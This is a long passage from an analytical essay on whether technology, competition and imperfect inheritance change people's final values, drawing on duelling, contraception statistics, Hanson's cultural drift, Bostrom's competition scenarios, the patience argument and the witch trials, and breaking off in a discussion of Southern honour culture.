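British gentlemen fought duels to defend their honour until about the middle of the nineteenth century. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that the custom lost its connection with honour as businessmen and tradesmen took it up and the press made fun of it. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made it possible for such men to duel, because few men outside the aristocracy had trained with a sword and a pistol took much less skill. As pistols replaced swords during the eighteenth century, duelling became less exclusive, so a duel no longer did much to show that a man was a gentleman. Duels also became less deadly, so greater danger does not explain the decline. Early pistols were inaccurate, and when they improved, duellists stood further apart and discouraged the use of sights.

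On this account, aristocrats still wanted honour and gave up duelling because it no longer brought them any. The optimist can accept that as a change in instrumental beliefs. But the historian Robert Shoemaker, whose research supplies many of the details, rejects the account. He found that the vast majority of London duellists were gentlemen both in 1660–1724 and in 1775–1800, although the share of other men rose. He thinks people came to expect gentleness and self-control of a gentleman, and that lawsuits and newspaper statements gave men other ways to protect their reputations. If he is right about the new ideal, final values may well have changed, but pistols played little part in changing them.

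Concern for farm animals has grown in Western countries since the 1960s, but so has meat production, and technology has contributed to both. Vaccines and antibiotics made factory farming possible, and activists used cameras to show the public what it involves. The effect of meat substitutes is not yet clear.

Hopster and colleagues suggest two ways a good meat substitute could change people's behaviour. Some people already think factory farming is wrong but do not want to lose the taste of meat, and a substitute would let them act on their view with little sacrifice. Others avoid the question because they might not like the answer, and they may be readier to face it if they have less to give up. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants similarly argues that the case against slavery grew stronger when its critics could point to wage labour as a workable alternative. Neither group of meat-eaters needs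 new final values. If the people who avoided the question already thought needless suffering was bad, they would only be drawing a conclusion they had put off.

From these cases, the pill and a fourth case about the plough, Hopster and colleagues draw five general roles for technology:

- It changes which actions are open to people.
- It changes what those actions cost and what people gain from them.
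- It can unsettle an established norm, as pistols did by bringing in new participants.
- It can create a "moral niche", an environment in which some norms survive more easily than others, as unequal gender norms seem to have done where farmers used ploughs.
- It serves as a tool for people who want to change a moral order and for people who want to keep it.

Hopster and colleagues warn that technology is never the only cause, and they deliberately leave aside whether the changes were progress.

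### Which mechanisms reach final values

Danaher and Sætra's mechanisms can be sorted by what each changes first and by how it might go on to change final values.

| Mechanism | What changes first | How final values might change |
|---|---|---|
| New options | What people can do | They come to love the new activity for its own sake |
| Decision costs | The price of acting on a value | They give up an expensive value, or stop teaching it |
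| New relationships | Whom people deal with | They come to care about strangers for their own sake |
| Burdens and expectations | What others demand of them | Their children grow up feeling the demand as a duty |
| Balance of power | Who gets their way | The stronger side decides what children learn |
| Perception | Beliefs, or the way people picture what they know | They care more or less about something without learning any new fact |

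Optimists can accept everything in the middle column, because none of it requires people to want anything new for its own sake.

Technology can change final values most directly when it creates new relationships or alters perception. The travellers and traders Shermer describes may have come to care about strangers, in addition to dropping false beliefs about them. A drone operator knows that he is killing people, just as a soldier with a knife does, but the distance may make the killing matter less to him, even though he has learned nothing that would justify the difference.

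A change in how hard something is to get can also change final values, but more slowly. Danaher and Sætra suggest that when the truth is hard to find online, people may go there for reassurance or a sense of belonging instead. They add that people may prize the truth more because it is scarce, so the direction of the change is hard to predict. A man who settles for reassurance because checking the news takes too long still values the truth, but in time he may stop caring about it.

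### Contraception as a test

Contraception seems at first only to make sex outside marriage less risky, by reducing the chance of pregnancy. Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, collected US figures showing when behaviour and approval changed.

| Year | Women who had premarital sex by age 19 | All women with a permissive attitude to it | Yearly risk of pregnancy |
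|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 6% | no figure | 72% |
| 1968 | about 40% | 15% | 54% (1965–69) |
| 1983 | 73% | 45% | 48% (1980–82), then 37% (1983–88) |
| 2002 | 75% | no figure | 28% |

A permissive attitude here means thinking that sex before marriage is not wrong, or is wrong only sometimes. The risk of pregnancy is an estimate for a sexually active teenage girl, based on the contraception that girls actually used, if any. It therefore falls less than the risk that Danaher and Sætra cite for effective contraception, which drops from over 85 per cent to under 5 per cent.

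Approval clearly lagged behind behaviour, but the comparison exaggerates the lag because it uses the behaviour of 19-year-olds and the opinions of women of all ages. The pill, approved in the United States in 1960, had very little effect on teenagers because few of them used it. The risk of pregnancy does not explain the timing well either. Premarital sex rose by about 33 percentage points between 1968 and 1983, while the estimated risk fell only from 54 to 48 per cent by the early 1980s. Something else must have contributed, such as the example of friends or the legalisation of abortion in 1973.

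Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a model to explain how better contraception could change attitudes. A girl in the model has premarital sex if she would enjoy it more than

f × (S − P + L)

where f is her chance of getting pregnant, S is the shame she would feel about having a child outside marriage, P is how much her friends' behaviour eases that shame, and L is the damage to her future earnings and marriage. The model puts f, over the whole of the teenage years, at 0.45 in 1900 and 0.20 in 2000. Suppose the terms in brackets add up to 10. The enjoyment needed then falls from 4.5 to 2, with no change in anyone's values.

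The shame comes from her parents, who instil it because they want her to have a good life. This takes effort, which is less worthwhile once pregnancy is less likely. If they instil less, and the sum in brackets falls from 10 to 7, the enjoyment needed falls further, to 1.4. This time the girl's own values have changed, because she minds the outcome less. Her parents still want the same thing for her as their own parents wanted for them, but under new conditions this leads them to raise a daughter with different values.

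In the simulation, the share of girls who have premarital sex rises from 26 to 64 per cent. If parents had kept instilling as much shame as in 1900, it would have reached 53 per cent, so the change in upbringing adds 11 of the 38 points. With the new upbringing but the old contraception, the share would have been 43 per cent, so upbringing adds 17 points if its effect is counted first. Either way, the change in upbringing accounts for less than half of the rise.

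These results depend on the model, which starts at 26 per cent when the true figure for 1900 was 6 per cent. Parents in the model also keep up their efforts until the 1980s, although approval had tripled by 1983. The model's proxy for approval is the share of living women who had premarital sex when they were young, so its lag comes entirely from older generations dying and younger ones replacing them.

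Generational replacement alone probably cannot explain the change between the surveys. If women who came of age between 1968 and 1983 made up a third of all adult women by 1983, the total would have reached only 43 per cent, even if all of them were permissive and the rest stayed at 15 per cent. The recorded figure was 45 per cent. Some older women probably changed their minds, unless the gap comes from differences between the surveys, which may be large. Another study, cited by Hopster and colleagues, found that 29 per cent of Americans in the early 1970s thought premarital sex "not wrong at all", whereas only 15 per cent of women in 1968 counted as permissive under a looser definition.

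People who stopped condemning premarital sex might still have kept their final values, since perhaps they had condemned it because of its consequences. An English statute of 1610 punished unmarried mothers whose children might become a cost to the parish, which suggests that the authorities cared a good deal about the money. In Paris in the 1860s, a working woman earned between 250 and 600 francs a year. Her rent, clothing, heat and light cost about 300, and a wet nurse would have cost another 300. Parents had good reason to fear a birth outside marriage, and better contraception reduced that risk.

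But the economist Marina Adshade argues that as premarital sex became acceptable, more couples had children outside marriage, because they used no contraception or because it failed, and the stigma attached to those births faded too. If this explanation were right and people had condemned premarital sex only because it led to such births, they should have gone on condemning the births, which contraception made easier to avoid but no less harmful. Optimists can answer that unmarried mothers became less poor for other reasons, and this may explain part of the change. It doesn't explain why people stopped admiring chastity in those who had valued it for its own sake. The New Haven magistrate who fined an unmarried couple in 1648 called what they had done a sin, and he would probably still have called it one if they had used a reliable condom.

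The evidence therefore favours the view that contraception helped to change final values, mainly from one generation to the next. How much of the change it caused is uncertain, since women's work and growing individualism also contributed.

### Social morality and moral truth

A defender of moral progress can accept all of this and deny that it matters. Danaher and Sætra say that they are describing social morality, meaning what people believe and do, and that moral truth may be the same at all times and places. If it is, technology may have helped people see it more clearly. Telescopes changed what astronomers believed about the planets, and nobody trusts those beliefs less because an instrument caused them. Perhaps contraception likewise let people see that much of the old shame was pointless and cruel.

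This objection is right that values can drift and still improve. But astronomers could check one telescope against another, and against predictions of where a planet would appear, whereas there is no agreed test of that kind for moral beliefs.

The causal story also weakens one common reason for trusting progress, that people who live with a change come to approve of it. Suppose we think a change is equally likely to be good or bad. If people come to approve of 90 per cent of good changes and only 30 per cent of bad ones, their approval raises the probability that the change was good from 50 to 75 per cent. But if the technology leads them to approve of 80 per cent of bad changes as well, their approval raises that probability only to about 53 per cent. Present satisfaction with the sexual revolution is therefore weak evidence that it was an improvement, though it may have been one.

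How far we trust a change in behaviour should depend on how technology brought it about. Someone who gives up factory-farmed meat because a substitute tastes as good is acting on values she already had, and the world has improved by those values. A drone operator who comes to feel less about killing has moved away from his earlier values, and his peace of mind is not evidence for or against the change.

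## The case that competition and imperfect inheritance shift values, and the reply that far-sighted values last

Parents in the contraception model changed their daughters' values by choosing how much shame to teach. A population's values can also change without anyone choosing to change them, through selection among families, firms and countries or through errors in passing values from one generation to the next.

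Some writers fear that strong selection would strip away whatever people value that does not help them compete. Hanson instead fears weak selection, because he thinks competition between cultures used to keep their norms functional and no longer does. In reply to the first fear, some effective altruists argue that people who care about the distant future will win the competition and will mostly want good things.

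### What strong selection removes

Imagine a valley in which half the families keep every seventh day for music and the rest work through it. All the children follow their parents. If the working families raise 20 per cent more children who survive, the musical families will fall from half the population to a tenth in about 12 generations, without anyone having to stop loving music. If the advantage is only 2 per cent, the same fall will take about 111 generations.

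In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what competition might eliminate among beings who could redesign themselves. In one scenario, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their work to standard modules, until the economy still grows but contains nothing conscious. In another, the beings stay conscious but give up play, art, love and conversation. Bostrom thinks humans do many of these things partly because they show ability in ways that take effort and are hard to fake. If people could prove their abilities with less effort, such as by letting an auditor inspect them, competition would no longer reward these displays. He argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent these outcomes.

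Competition can also destroy something that every competitor values. Suppose the ten shops in a town all close on Sundays, and all ten owners like the day off. Then one shop opens on Sundays and takes customers from the other nine, which have to open too. Each shop ends up with the same share of customers as before, but nobody has a day off, and no owner can undo this alone. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is about traps of this kind, and is named after a god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children in return for victory.

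Such traps have not yet consumed everything people care about, for several reasons. In rich times a shop can close on Sunday and still survive. Human bodies limit how hard people can compete, since a worker who never sleeps soon produces less. Firms have to please their customers and attract workers, and politicians have to please voters, so some competition serves people's values directly. The shopkeepers can also ask the council to ban Sunday trading.

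New technology could weaken each of these protections. A drug that replaced sleep would remove a bodily limit. If a machine did the shop assistants' work, the owner would no longer have to offer conditions they would accept. Minds that could copy themselves in an afternoon would use up any surplus much faster than human families can. Laws would still help, but only if the lawmakers were not in a similar race with other countries.

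*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are wholly selfish, and that niceness can triumph if they are only 95 per cent selfish. A little unselfishness could help the shopkeepers, who might keep a promise to stay closed or shun whoever broke it. But this unselfishness also has to survive selection. If it reduces its holders' growth by 1 per cent in each generation, and they start as 95 per cent of the population, they will become a minority after about 290 generations. If it lets them cooperate in ways that selfish people cannot, their numbers may grow faster instead. So the reply depends on whether niceness helps or hinders its holders' growth, and on how quickly people who lack it can exploit those who have it.

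### Hanson's fear of weak selection

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares a culture to a car. A driver can stay on a winding road if she sees the bends in time and the steering responds quickly, but she will crash if the car is too fast or the steering too loose. Hanson thinks humanity owes its success to people copying one another's behaviour while selection weeds out the behaviours that work badly. This process keeps a culture well adapted only if variety and selection are strong enough to keep up with changing conditions and the culture's own drift.

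He argues that they were three hundred years ago. The world's population doubled about once in a thousand years, so conditions changed slowly. The hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures were all reluctant to change and largely independent of one another. War, famine and disease frequently put them under pressure, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that adopted norms that worked badly.

Since then, each of these conditions has worsened. For well over a century, the world economy has taken less than twenty years to double. The peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and Hanson believes a single elite culture now dominates the world. Health, wealth and peace mean cultures hardly ever die. People also admire activists who push for large cultural changes, and Hanson thinks most of those changes have little to do with what helps a culture survive. The main remaining selection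 pressure is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

Hanson worries about drift in norms that people find hard to change alone. A couple who want to marry at 19 and raise eight children will struggle in a city where schools, landlords and employers all expect something else, so people there learn little about whether that way of life would work. He does not think all behaviour is drifting. A shop can try a new till without asking anyone, and other shops will copy it if it works. He thinks this kind of innovation is faster than ever.

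*Our Big Oops* describes two ways such norms can go wrong. They may wander unpredictably, which fits the definition of random drift. They may also revert to older human dispositions that cultural selection had suppressed. On this account, farming societies had turned foragers into people who worked hard, obeyed, fought, prayed and had many children. Now that the pressure is gone, their descendants are becoming more like foragers again, with more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity. This second change is value drift in a particular direction, and some of it is also moral progress by many people's standards.

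In *Beware Moral Fashion*, Hanson suggests a mechanism for this drift in values. People who join a successful change early look clever and well connected, so they gain status even if the change isn't an improvement. This only works where nobody can easily prove them wrong. Clothes, music and politics have fashions because people disagree about how much each merit should count, while screws have almost no fashions because engineers agree on what makes a good one. Morals are open to the same disagreement as clothes. But cost and discomfort limit how far fashions in clothes can go, and Hanson sees no obvious limit on morals.

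Whether moral change has limits matters to anyone who hopes to correct for fashion. The essayist Paul Graham also believes in moral fashions, and looks for general ways to find what people in a given age cannot say. Hanson reads him as assuming that morals fluctuate within a limited range. If they do, someone could find the most distorted moral beliefs of her own time and replace them with an average from other times. But if each generation's fashion starts where the last one ended, an average of the last ten generations may be far from the original values.

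In a comment on the post, a reader objected that moral change does not look random and seems to head roughly towards utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible. Hanson's claim allows for this, since he says that the random walk may have a trend. But fashion does not explain a trend. It could come from the forager dispositions, from the new relationships that trade and travel bring, or from reasoning, in which case it would not be value drift.

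### An illustration of the lag

A small model shows why weak selection and rapid change are worse together. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its two quantities. Suppose we can place a norm on a line, such as the number of children a couple should have or how far people should obey their elders. On the same line is the norm that would best help the group survive under present conditions. Each generation, changing conditions move this best-adapted norm by m units, and selection closes a fraction s of the gap that was there before. Then

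new gap = (1 − s) × old gap + m

The gap stops growing when selection removes as much of it each generation as change adds, so that s × gap = m. The gap therefore settles at m/s. If m is 1, it settles at 2 units when selection removes half the gap each generation, and at 20 units when selection removes a twentieth.

| Generations since change began | Gap when s = 0.5 | Gap when s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
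| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 18.5 |
| In the long run | 2.0 | 20.0 |

Slower change would help as much as stronger selection. If m were 0.1, as it might have been for Hanson's peasants, even the weaker selection would hold the gap to 2 units. A steady pull away from the best-adapted norm, such as the return to forager habits, has the same effect as a larger m. Random fashions also make the gap fluctuate around its settled value. If each generation's fashion typically shifts the norm by 1 unit in either direction, the gap will typically vary by a little over 1 unit under the stronger selection and by about 3 under the weaker.

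The gap also opens slowly when selection is weak. After five generations, or roughly 125 years, it has reached less than a quarter of its final size. If Hanson is right that conditions changed well over a century ago, most of the harm is still to come, so the current success of rich societies is weak evidence against him. The delay also makes his claim hard to test.

The model doesn't specify how selection closes the gap. Hanson mostly has in mind cultures that collapse or lose ground to their neighbours, but people can also see that a norm is failing and drop it. Many societies gave up slavery without dying out. If such corrections are common, s could be fairly high even in a peaceful world. Hanson answers that people copy those with high status, and that the signs of status are drifting too. This is a fair point about tastes and manners, but it is less convincing where people can compare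 results, such as when voters notice that a neighbouring country's pensions are solvent and theirs are not.

Hanson's best evidence is falling fertility, since a group that keeps having too few children will shrink, but this does not show that values have drifted. If housing and schooling cost more than they used to, couples who value children as much as their grandparents did may have fewer of them. Hanson's other examples include mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and heavy spending on medicine and education. These may be bad, but *Our Big Oops* does not show that they reduce anyone's chances of survival or that shared norms cause them.

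Hanson also grants that some changes in values are responses, evolved long ago, to conditions such as crowding, disease and high mortality. For example, people might inherit a tendency to want fewer children when most children survive. Such a change would still be value drift, but it would not be random and might suit the new conditions. Hanson thinks fashion explains most of the recent change, though he does not estimate its share.

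### Survival as a standard

The gap in the model measures how poorly a norm serves survival, not how morally bad it is. A rule that kept women at home bearing children might help a society outgrow its neighbours, but most people today would still condemn it. In that case, closing the gap would make the world worse by their values.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a related objection to a talk Hanson gave in 2024. Hanson asked his audience to look at culture from the outside, as a problem for humanity and not just for their own culture. The objection is that, from the outside, selection is working as it should when a more fertile culture replaces a dying one. The losses Hanson named were centuries of falling population and little innovation, a less liberal world, and the disappearance of much that people are now creating. Those are losses by the values of liberal,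 technological societies. If Hanson's complaint is that those values would lose out, the objector says, he could have made it without any theory of cultural evolution.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson answers that "maladaptive lineages go away". Anyone who wants to achieve anything through their descendants needs to have descendants, and so has a reason to care about survival.

The answer works for people with such aims, but it gives them a reason to value survival as a means, and surviving may require giving up the aim. The musical families could save their lineage by working on the seventh day, but their love of music might not survive, and they might reasonably prefer twelve generations with music to an unlimited number without it. People can also pass their values on to other people's children. Celibate monastic orders have lasted for many centuries by recruiting.

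Recruitment also matters for Hanson's forecast. He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, that innovation will slow to a stop, and that insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who double every twenty years, will come to dominate within a few centuries. They would then build a rich, peaceful culture of their own, which would also drift. A group of 300,000 that doubled every twenty years would reach nearly ten billion in three centuries. If it doubled every thirty years instead, it would reach only about 300 million.

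A group with high birth rates also has to keep enough of its children to grow. Suppose a sect makes up 2 per cent of the population and has eight children per couple, while everyone else has two. If all its children stay, it will be a majority in three generations. If only one in five stays, each couple leaves 1.6 members behind, and the sect shrinks. A wider culture that wins over other people's children can therefore outlast groups with far more births. The insular groups in Hanson's forecast have grown so far because they keep enough of their children, but it is uncertain whether they could still keep them as a majority, with no outside world to stay apart from.

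The proposed remedies conflict. Hanson considers splitting the world into many insular groups with deep differences, but thinks this would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. He says a revival of poverty, war and disease might also work, though it would obviously do severe harm. In *Beware Moral Fashion* he suggests a less painful option, in which a government adopts the policies that speculators expect to serve one constant long-term goal, such as reaching the stars. A world authority of the kind Bostrom's argument points towards would reduce variety further and might lock in mistaken values. But dividing the world into rival groups would bring back the competition Bostrom fears.

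Both fears could be justified, at different times. Selection might be weak while people are rich and few groups multiply quickly, then become strong again once fast-growing groups have used up the surplus. Norms would then drift for several centuries before competition eliminated many of them, and those that survived might not include any that people value now.

### The argument that patience wins

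The effective altruists reply that people who plan equally well can compete equally well, even if they want quite different things. Suppose Anna wants the world to be full of happy people, and Boris wants it to be full of his own descendants. If Anna spends everything she has on making people happy now while Boris buys land, his descendants will end up owning the land. So if she cares about the distant future, Anna will buy land too and pay for happiness later. Both of them need to stay alive, gather resources and defend what they have, so competition gives neither an advantage over the other.

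Proponents of the argument have to explain why history does not look like this. One reason is that animals act on hunger, fear and lust rather than working backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that multiplied were those whose immediate desires happened to lead to more offspring. Humans plan further ahead, but not reliably over centuries. Organisations seem to have a similar weakness. A company that pursues growth for its own sake will often outgrow one that first has to work out whether growth would serve its purpose.

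Another reason is that humans pass on their values imperfectly. A woman who cares about the year 3000 cannot make sure that her children will. The founder of a charity has to hire staff, and the charity's values gradually drift back towards those of the people available for hire. Selection cannot build up a trait that disappears every generation or two, however useful it is.

Defenders of the argument think that machine intelligence might allow people to pass on values accurately, because its makers could choose its values directly. If values were passed on accurately, they argue, selection would favour those who cared most about the distant future, since they would save more than others and use political power to shape the next century rather than to win the next vote. These people would be patient, but they need not be selfish.

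An example with money shows how large the effect could be. Two groups of investors both earn 5 per cent a year. The impatient group spends enough that its wealth grows by 1 per cent a year, and the patient group spends less, so its wealth grows by 3 per cent. If the patient group starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, it will have about 7 per cent after a century and 78 per cent after three. But this assumes that every heir is as patient as the founders. If heirs take over every thirty years and less than about 56 per cent of the patient group's wealth passes to patient heirs, the losses at inheritance will outweigh the gains from faster growth, as they can for the sect, and the group's share will shrink from the start.

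The last part of the argument links patience to good values. Someone who cares only about what happens to her in her lifetime has no reason to shape the year 3000, so selection would gradually remove narrow selfishness and leave people's views about how the world should go. Defenders expect these views to resemble the moral views people profess today, and to become more alike as people reflect on them. They add that altruists could produce most of the value in the world even with little of the wealth, because nobody else would be trying to. If money did a thousand times as much good when its owner aimed to do good, altruists with 1 per cent of the wealth would do about ten times as much good as everyone else together.

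This reply addresses Bostrom's fear better than Hanson's. It depends on accurate inheritance and effective selection, and Hanson thinks selection is now too weak to correct shared norms. He forecasts that religious groups will spread by having many children, which fits part of the argument, since some people may have children in order to influence the future. But most people who care about the year 3000 cannot yet reliably pass that concern on.

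Anna also has to decide when to spend. If she diverts 1 per cent of her wealth to happiness each year while Boris diverts nothing, and they are otherwise equal, her share of their joint wealth will fall from half to less than 1 per cent in 500 years. She can avoid this by putting off the spending, but she will face the same choice next year. In a competition that never ended, selection would favour people who never spent anything on what they valued, which is close to the outcome Bostrom fears. Waiting will get Anna the happiness she values only if the competition eases at some point. She and Boris might agree to stop expanding, or run out of land to claim, or find that the happiness she pays for also makes her workers more productive.

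### When the far-sighted have other aims

People can care about the distant future without being kind. A nationalist may want his country to rule for a thousand years, and a religious zealot may want every future generation to share her faith. Critics of the patience argument have used the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, to show how much such people matter.

The equation describes how each group's share of a population changes. If x is a group's share, f its growth rate and F the average growth rate of the whole population, weighted by the groups' shares, then

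dx/dt = x × (f − F)

The left-hand side is how fast a group's share is changing. The share rises when the group grows faster than average and falls when it grows more slowly. For the same difference from the average, a large group's share changes more than a small one's. Growth includes converts as well as births.

In the favourable case, far-sighted people with good values start as 1 per cent of the population, everyone else is short-sighted, and the far-sighted grow 10 per cent faster. Their share reaches about 2 per cent after 7 steps, 5 per cent after about 17 and half after nearly 50, and eventually approaches the whole population. Becoming a majority would take less than a lifetime if each step is a year, but more than a thousand years of consistently favourable conditions if each step is a generation.

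The example can include fanatics, who also care about the distant future. The far-sighted people with good values have a growth rate of 1.5 and start with 1 per cent. The fanatics have a rate of 1.8 and start with 0.2 per cent. Short-sighted people have a rate of 1 and start with the remaining 98.8 per cent.

| Time | Far-sighted with good values | Fanatics | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
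| 4 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| 12 | 11.7% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | almost none |

The share of people with good values at first rises about twentyfold, at the expense of the short-sighted, and peaks at 20 per cent shortly after time 8. By then there are so many fanatics that the average growth rate has reached 1.5, the same as that of the people with good values, whose share falls as the average rises further. If we work in separate generations instead of continuous time, the peak is higher, at about 28 per cent, but the share still declines afterwards. Someone at time 4 who looked only at the first column might well conclude that the future was safe.

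The result depends on the fanatics keeping their lead, and there is reason to doubt that they would. Fanatical movements often recruit quickly in times of fear and crisis and then collapse. Suppose ten fanatical groups take turns growing, so that in each turn one doubles in size while the other nine shrink to 0.8 times their size. People with good values multiply by 1.5 every turn, so some fanatical group is always growing faster than they are. Yet if they start at 5 per cent of the population and the ten groups share the rest equally, they will make up more than nine tenths of it after each group has had one turn. The outcome depends on average growth over a long period, and nobody knows what the averages will be.

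A group's influence also depends on more than its numbers. People with good values may cooperate more easily and reason better, which would give each of them more influence. But fanatics may gain influence by being readier to seize power and silence opponents. People who know how uncertain the distant future and their own moral views are may also hold back from drastic action that others would take.

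The patience argument is about who tries to influence the future, but short-sighted people can also shape it without meaning to. A leader who dams a river to win the next election may determine where cities stand for a thousand years. Even people with good values and complete control might fail to bring about what they wanted, or find on reflection that they had wanted the wrong thing.

The growth rates in the example are invented, so it doesn't show that fanatics will win. But it does show that selection for patience isn't enough to prove that the future will be good. Defenders of the argument must also show that good values spread faster in the long run than every rival far-sighted creed, and they have given no strong evidence for that.

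### Evidence that would decide between the views

Better measurements of how values are inherited would help most. If we knew what share of a group's children kept its values and how fast it grew compared with others, we could tell whether its growth outweighed its copying errors. The patience argument works only if this is true of groups that plan for centuries. Old foundations and family fortunes offer a partial test, but a fair test would include all those founded at a given time, even the ones that failed. It would also check whether the survivors still pursue their founders' aims, since a change of purpose counts as drift even if the fortune lasts.

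Fertility could test Hanson's claim that shared norms no longer correct themselves. If births recovered in rich, peaceful countries because people changed their norms, collapse would be less necessary for weeding out bad norms than he thinks. If births stayed low even where governments had removed most of the cost of raising children, his explanation for low fertility would look better than one based on costs. The comparison would have to be between people who face similar prices and wages.

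If Bostrom is right, people will give up things they value as competition becomes harsher. Researchers could look for this now by comparing firms that barely cover their costs with firms in the same trade that have money to spare. Owners who abandon a custom when margins are thin and return to it when profits recover have probably kept their values, like the women who bound their feet again once the danger had passed. If their successors don't miss the custom, competition has probably begun to change final values as well as behaviour.

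The patience argument also needs evidence about what far-sighted people want. Its defenders have mostly relied on their impressions of academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical. A survey could ask people how much they would give up for the sake of the year 3000, and what they would want in return. If those willing to give up the most want happiness for whoever is alive then, copying values more accurately would be good, but if they mostly want their own nation or faith to prevail, more accurate copying would make the future worse by any standard that counts everyone.

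## Whether past moral changes corrected beliefs or changed values

Forecasts about future values depend on how people interpret past moral changes. If the famous changes were mostly corrections of fact, a civilisation that keeps learning should make more such corrections. If people came to care about different things, or found it easier to act on what they already cared about, there is much less reason to expect more knowledge to bring similar changes.

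### Witches and mousetraps

In *Mere Christianity* (1952), the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis gives the best-known argument that apparent changes in moral values are often changes in factual belief. Lewis believed that all people share one moral law, and a man objected that the English had put witches to death three hundred years earlier. Lewis answered that we don't execute witches now because we don't believe there are any. If we thought that some of our neighbours had got powers from the devil and were using them to kill people or drive them mad, he argued, we would surely agree that they deserved death if anyone did. He compared this to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he believes there are no mice in the house, whom nobody would call humane for stopping.

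Lewis and Shermer both think the witch trials ended because people stopped believing in witches. Shermer counts this as moral progress, while Lewis calls it an advance in knowledge and not a moral advance. Ending the trials improved practice by almost any standard, so it counts as moral progress in the sense used here. But if that explanation is right, nobody's final values had to change.

The order of events complicates Lewis's story. England's last certain executions for witchcraft were in 1682, but Parliament did not abolish the crime until 1736, and many people went on believing in witches after that. By the 1620s the Parlement of Paris, the highest court for much of France, was overturning most death sentences for witchcraft, although few of its judges denied that witches existed. They doubted that torture and village gossip could identify one. That was still a correction of fact, but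 not of the fact Lewis had in mind. It may also have involved values. A judge could refuse a confession made under torture because he thought it unreliable, or because he thought nobody should be treated that way.

Lewis's thought experiment is also dated. Britain still hanged murderers when he published it, but it has hanged nobody since 1964. If the British came to believe in murderous witches tomorrow, many would want the witches imprisoned rather than hanged, so restoring the old belief might not restore the old practice. This doesn't count against Lewis's explanation, because attitudes to hanging changed long after the trials ended. The end of the witch trials remains about as clear a case of corrected belief as history offers.

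Losing a belief in the supernatural may also have wider effects on what people value. Hanson's *Why Modernist Value Changes?* lists sixteen possible causes of the change in values over the last few centuries and reports informal polls on which mattered most. Among causes that loosened people's hold on old values, respondents put doubt about the supernatural first and confidence in rational analysis second. Hanson admits that a poll of historians would have been better, so the results are evidence only of what people think happened. A more interesting cause, further down his list, is that traditional authorities made claims about both facts and values, and people who found them wrong about the facts came to doubt them on the values too. A parishioner who decides that her priest was wrong about witches may stop listening to him about charity. If she had cared about the poor for their own sake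 and her care faded along with her respect for him, then a true discovery has led her values to drift.

### Different situations or different values

Karl Duncker, a Gestalt psychologist, generalised the point about witches in 1939. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* sets out Duncker's argument. Relativists point out that one society condemns what another accepts. Duncker replied that this proves a difference in values only if both societies are judging the same thing, and that often they are not. For example, people who condemned charging interest on loans to the desperate were judging a different act from people who accept interest on loans to businesses. Duncker hypothesised that the value people place on an act always follows from its meaning to them, and that the meaning follows from the context.

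Solomon Asch, who developed the idea in 1952, thought that absolutists and relativists both mistakenly take an act out of its setting and assume that it stays the same. Absolutists treat the act as right or wrong whatever the circumstances. Relativists collect these unconditional verdicts from different societies and conclude that they contradict one another.

Ragsdale asked people to rank a list of values and then explain what each one meant to them. People who ranked equality first meant something quite different by it from people who ranked it last. Such differences can mislead anyone who compares value surveys across countries or centuries, because a word can rise in the rankings when its meaning changes.

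But Duncker's hypothesis is hard to refute. If every difference in verdict counts as a sign that people understood the act differently, no evidence could show that their values differ. The hypothesis also leaves open whether people's understanding of an act shapes their verdict or the reverse. Ragsdale uses abortion as an example, since opponents generally see the foetus as fully human and supporters generally do not. Some people may oppose abortion because they see the foetus that way, while others may see it that way because they already oppose abortion. "Fully human" may also be partly a moral judgement.

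The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a case that would settle whether moral differences come from factual beliefs or from values. In 1954 he reported that Hopi children in the American southwest caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. An informant told him that nobody objected. *Empirical Perspectives on Ethics* (Doris and Stich, 2005) recounts that Brandt tried hard to find a factual belief that explained this, but could not. The Hopi did not think that birds were incapable of pain or that an afterlife would make up for it, and they apparently considered animals closer to human beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different attitudes to the same suffering, though he warned that ethnography rarely allows much confidence.

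The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea to challenge the evidence that the Hopi had different values. She argued that acts have meanings peculiar to their culture, so an outsider can never be sure that people from two cultures are talking about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* gives a good reply, which is that if observation and interviews cannot establish that the Hopi had different values, they cannot establish that the Hopi had the same values either.

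A larger body of evidence comes from the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that white southerners had inherited a culture of honour, in which a man has to answer an insult with force or lose his reputation. They traced it to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where animals were easy to steal and owners could not count on the law. In one study they sent employers around the country letters from a fictitious job applicant with a single conviction. In some letters he had killed a man who had boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to fight. In others he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but no more sympathetic to the thief.

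Nisbett and Cohen also had a man bump into white male students in a corridor at the University of Michigan and insult them. The table gives the approximate rise in two hormones between saliva samples.

| Students | Cortisol, not insulted | Cortisol, insulted | Testosterone, not insulted | Testosterone, insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | 40% | 85% | 4% | 14% |
| Northern | 40% | 35% | 4% | 5% |

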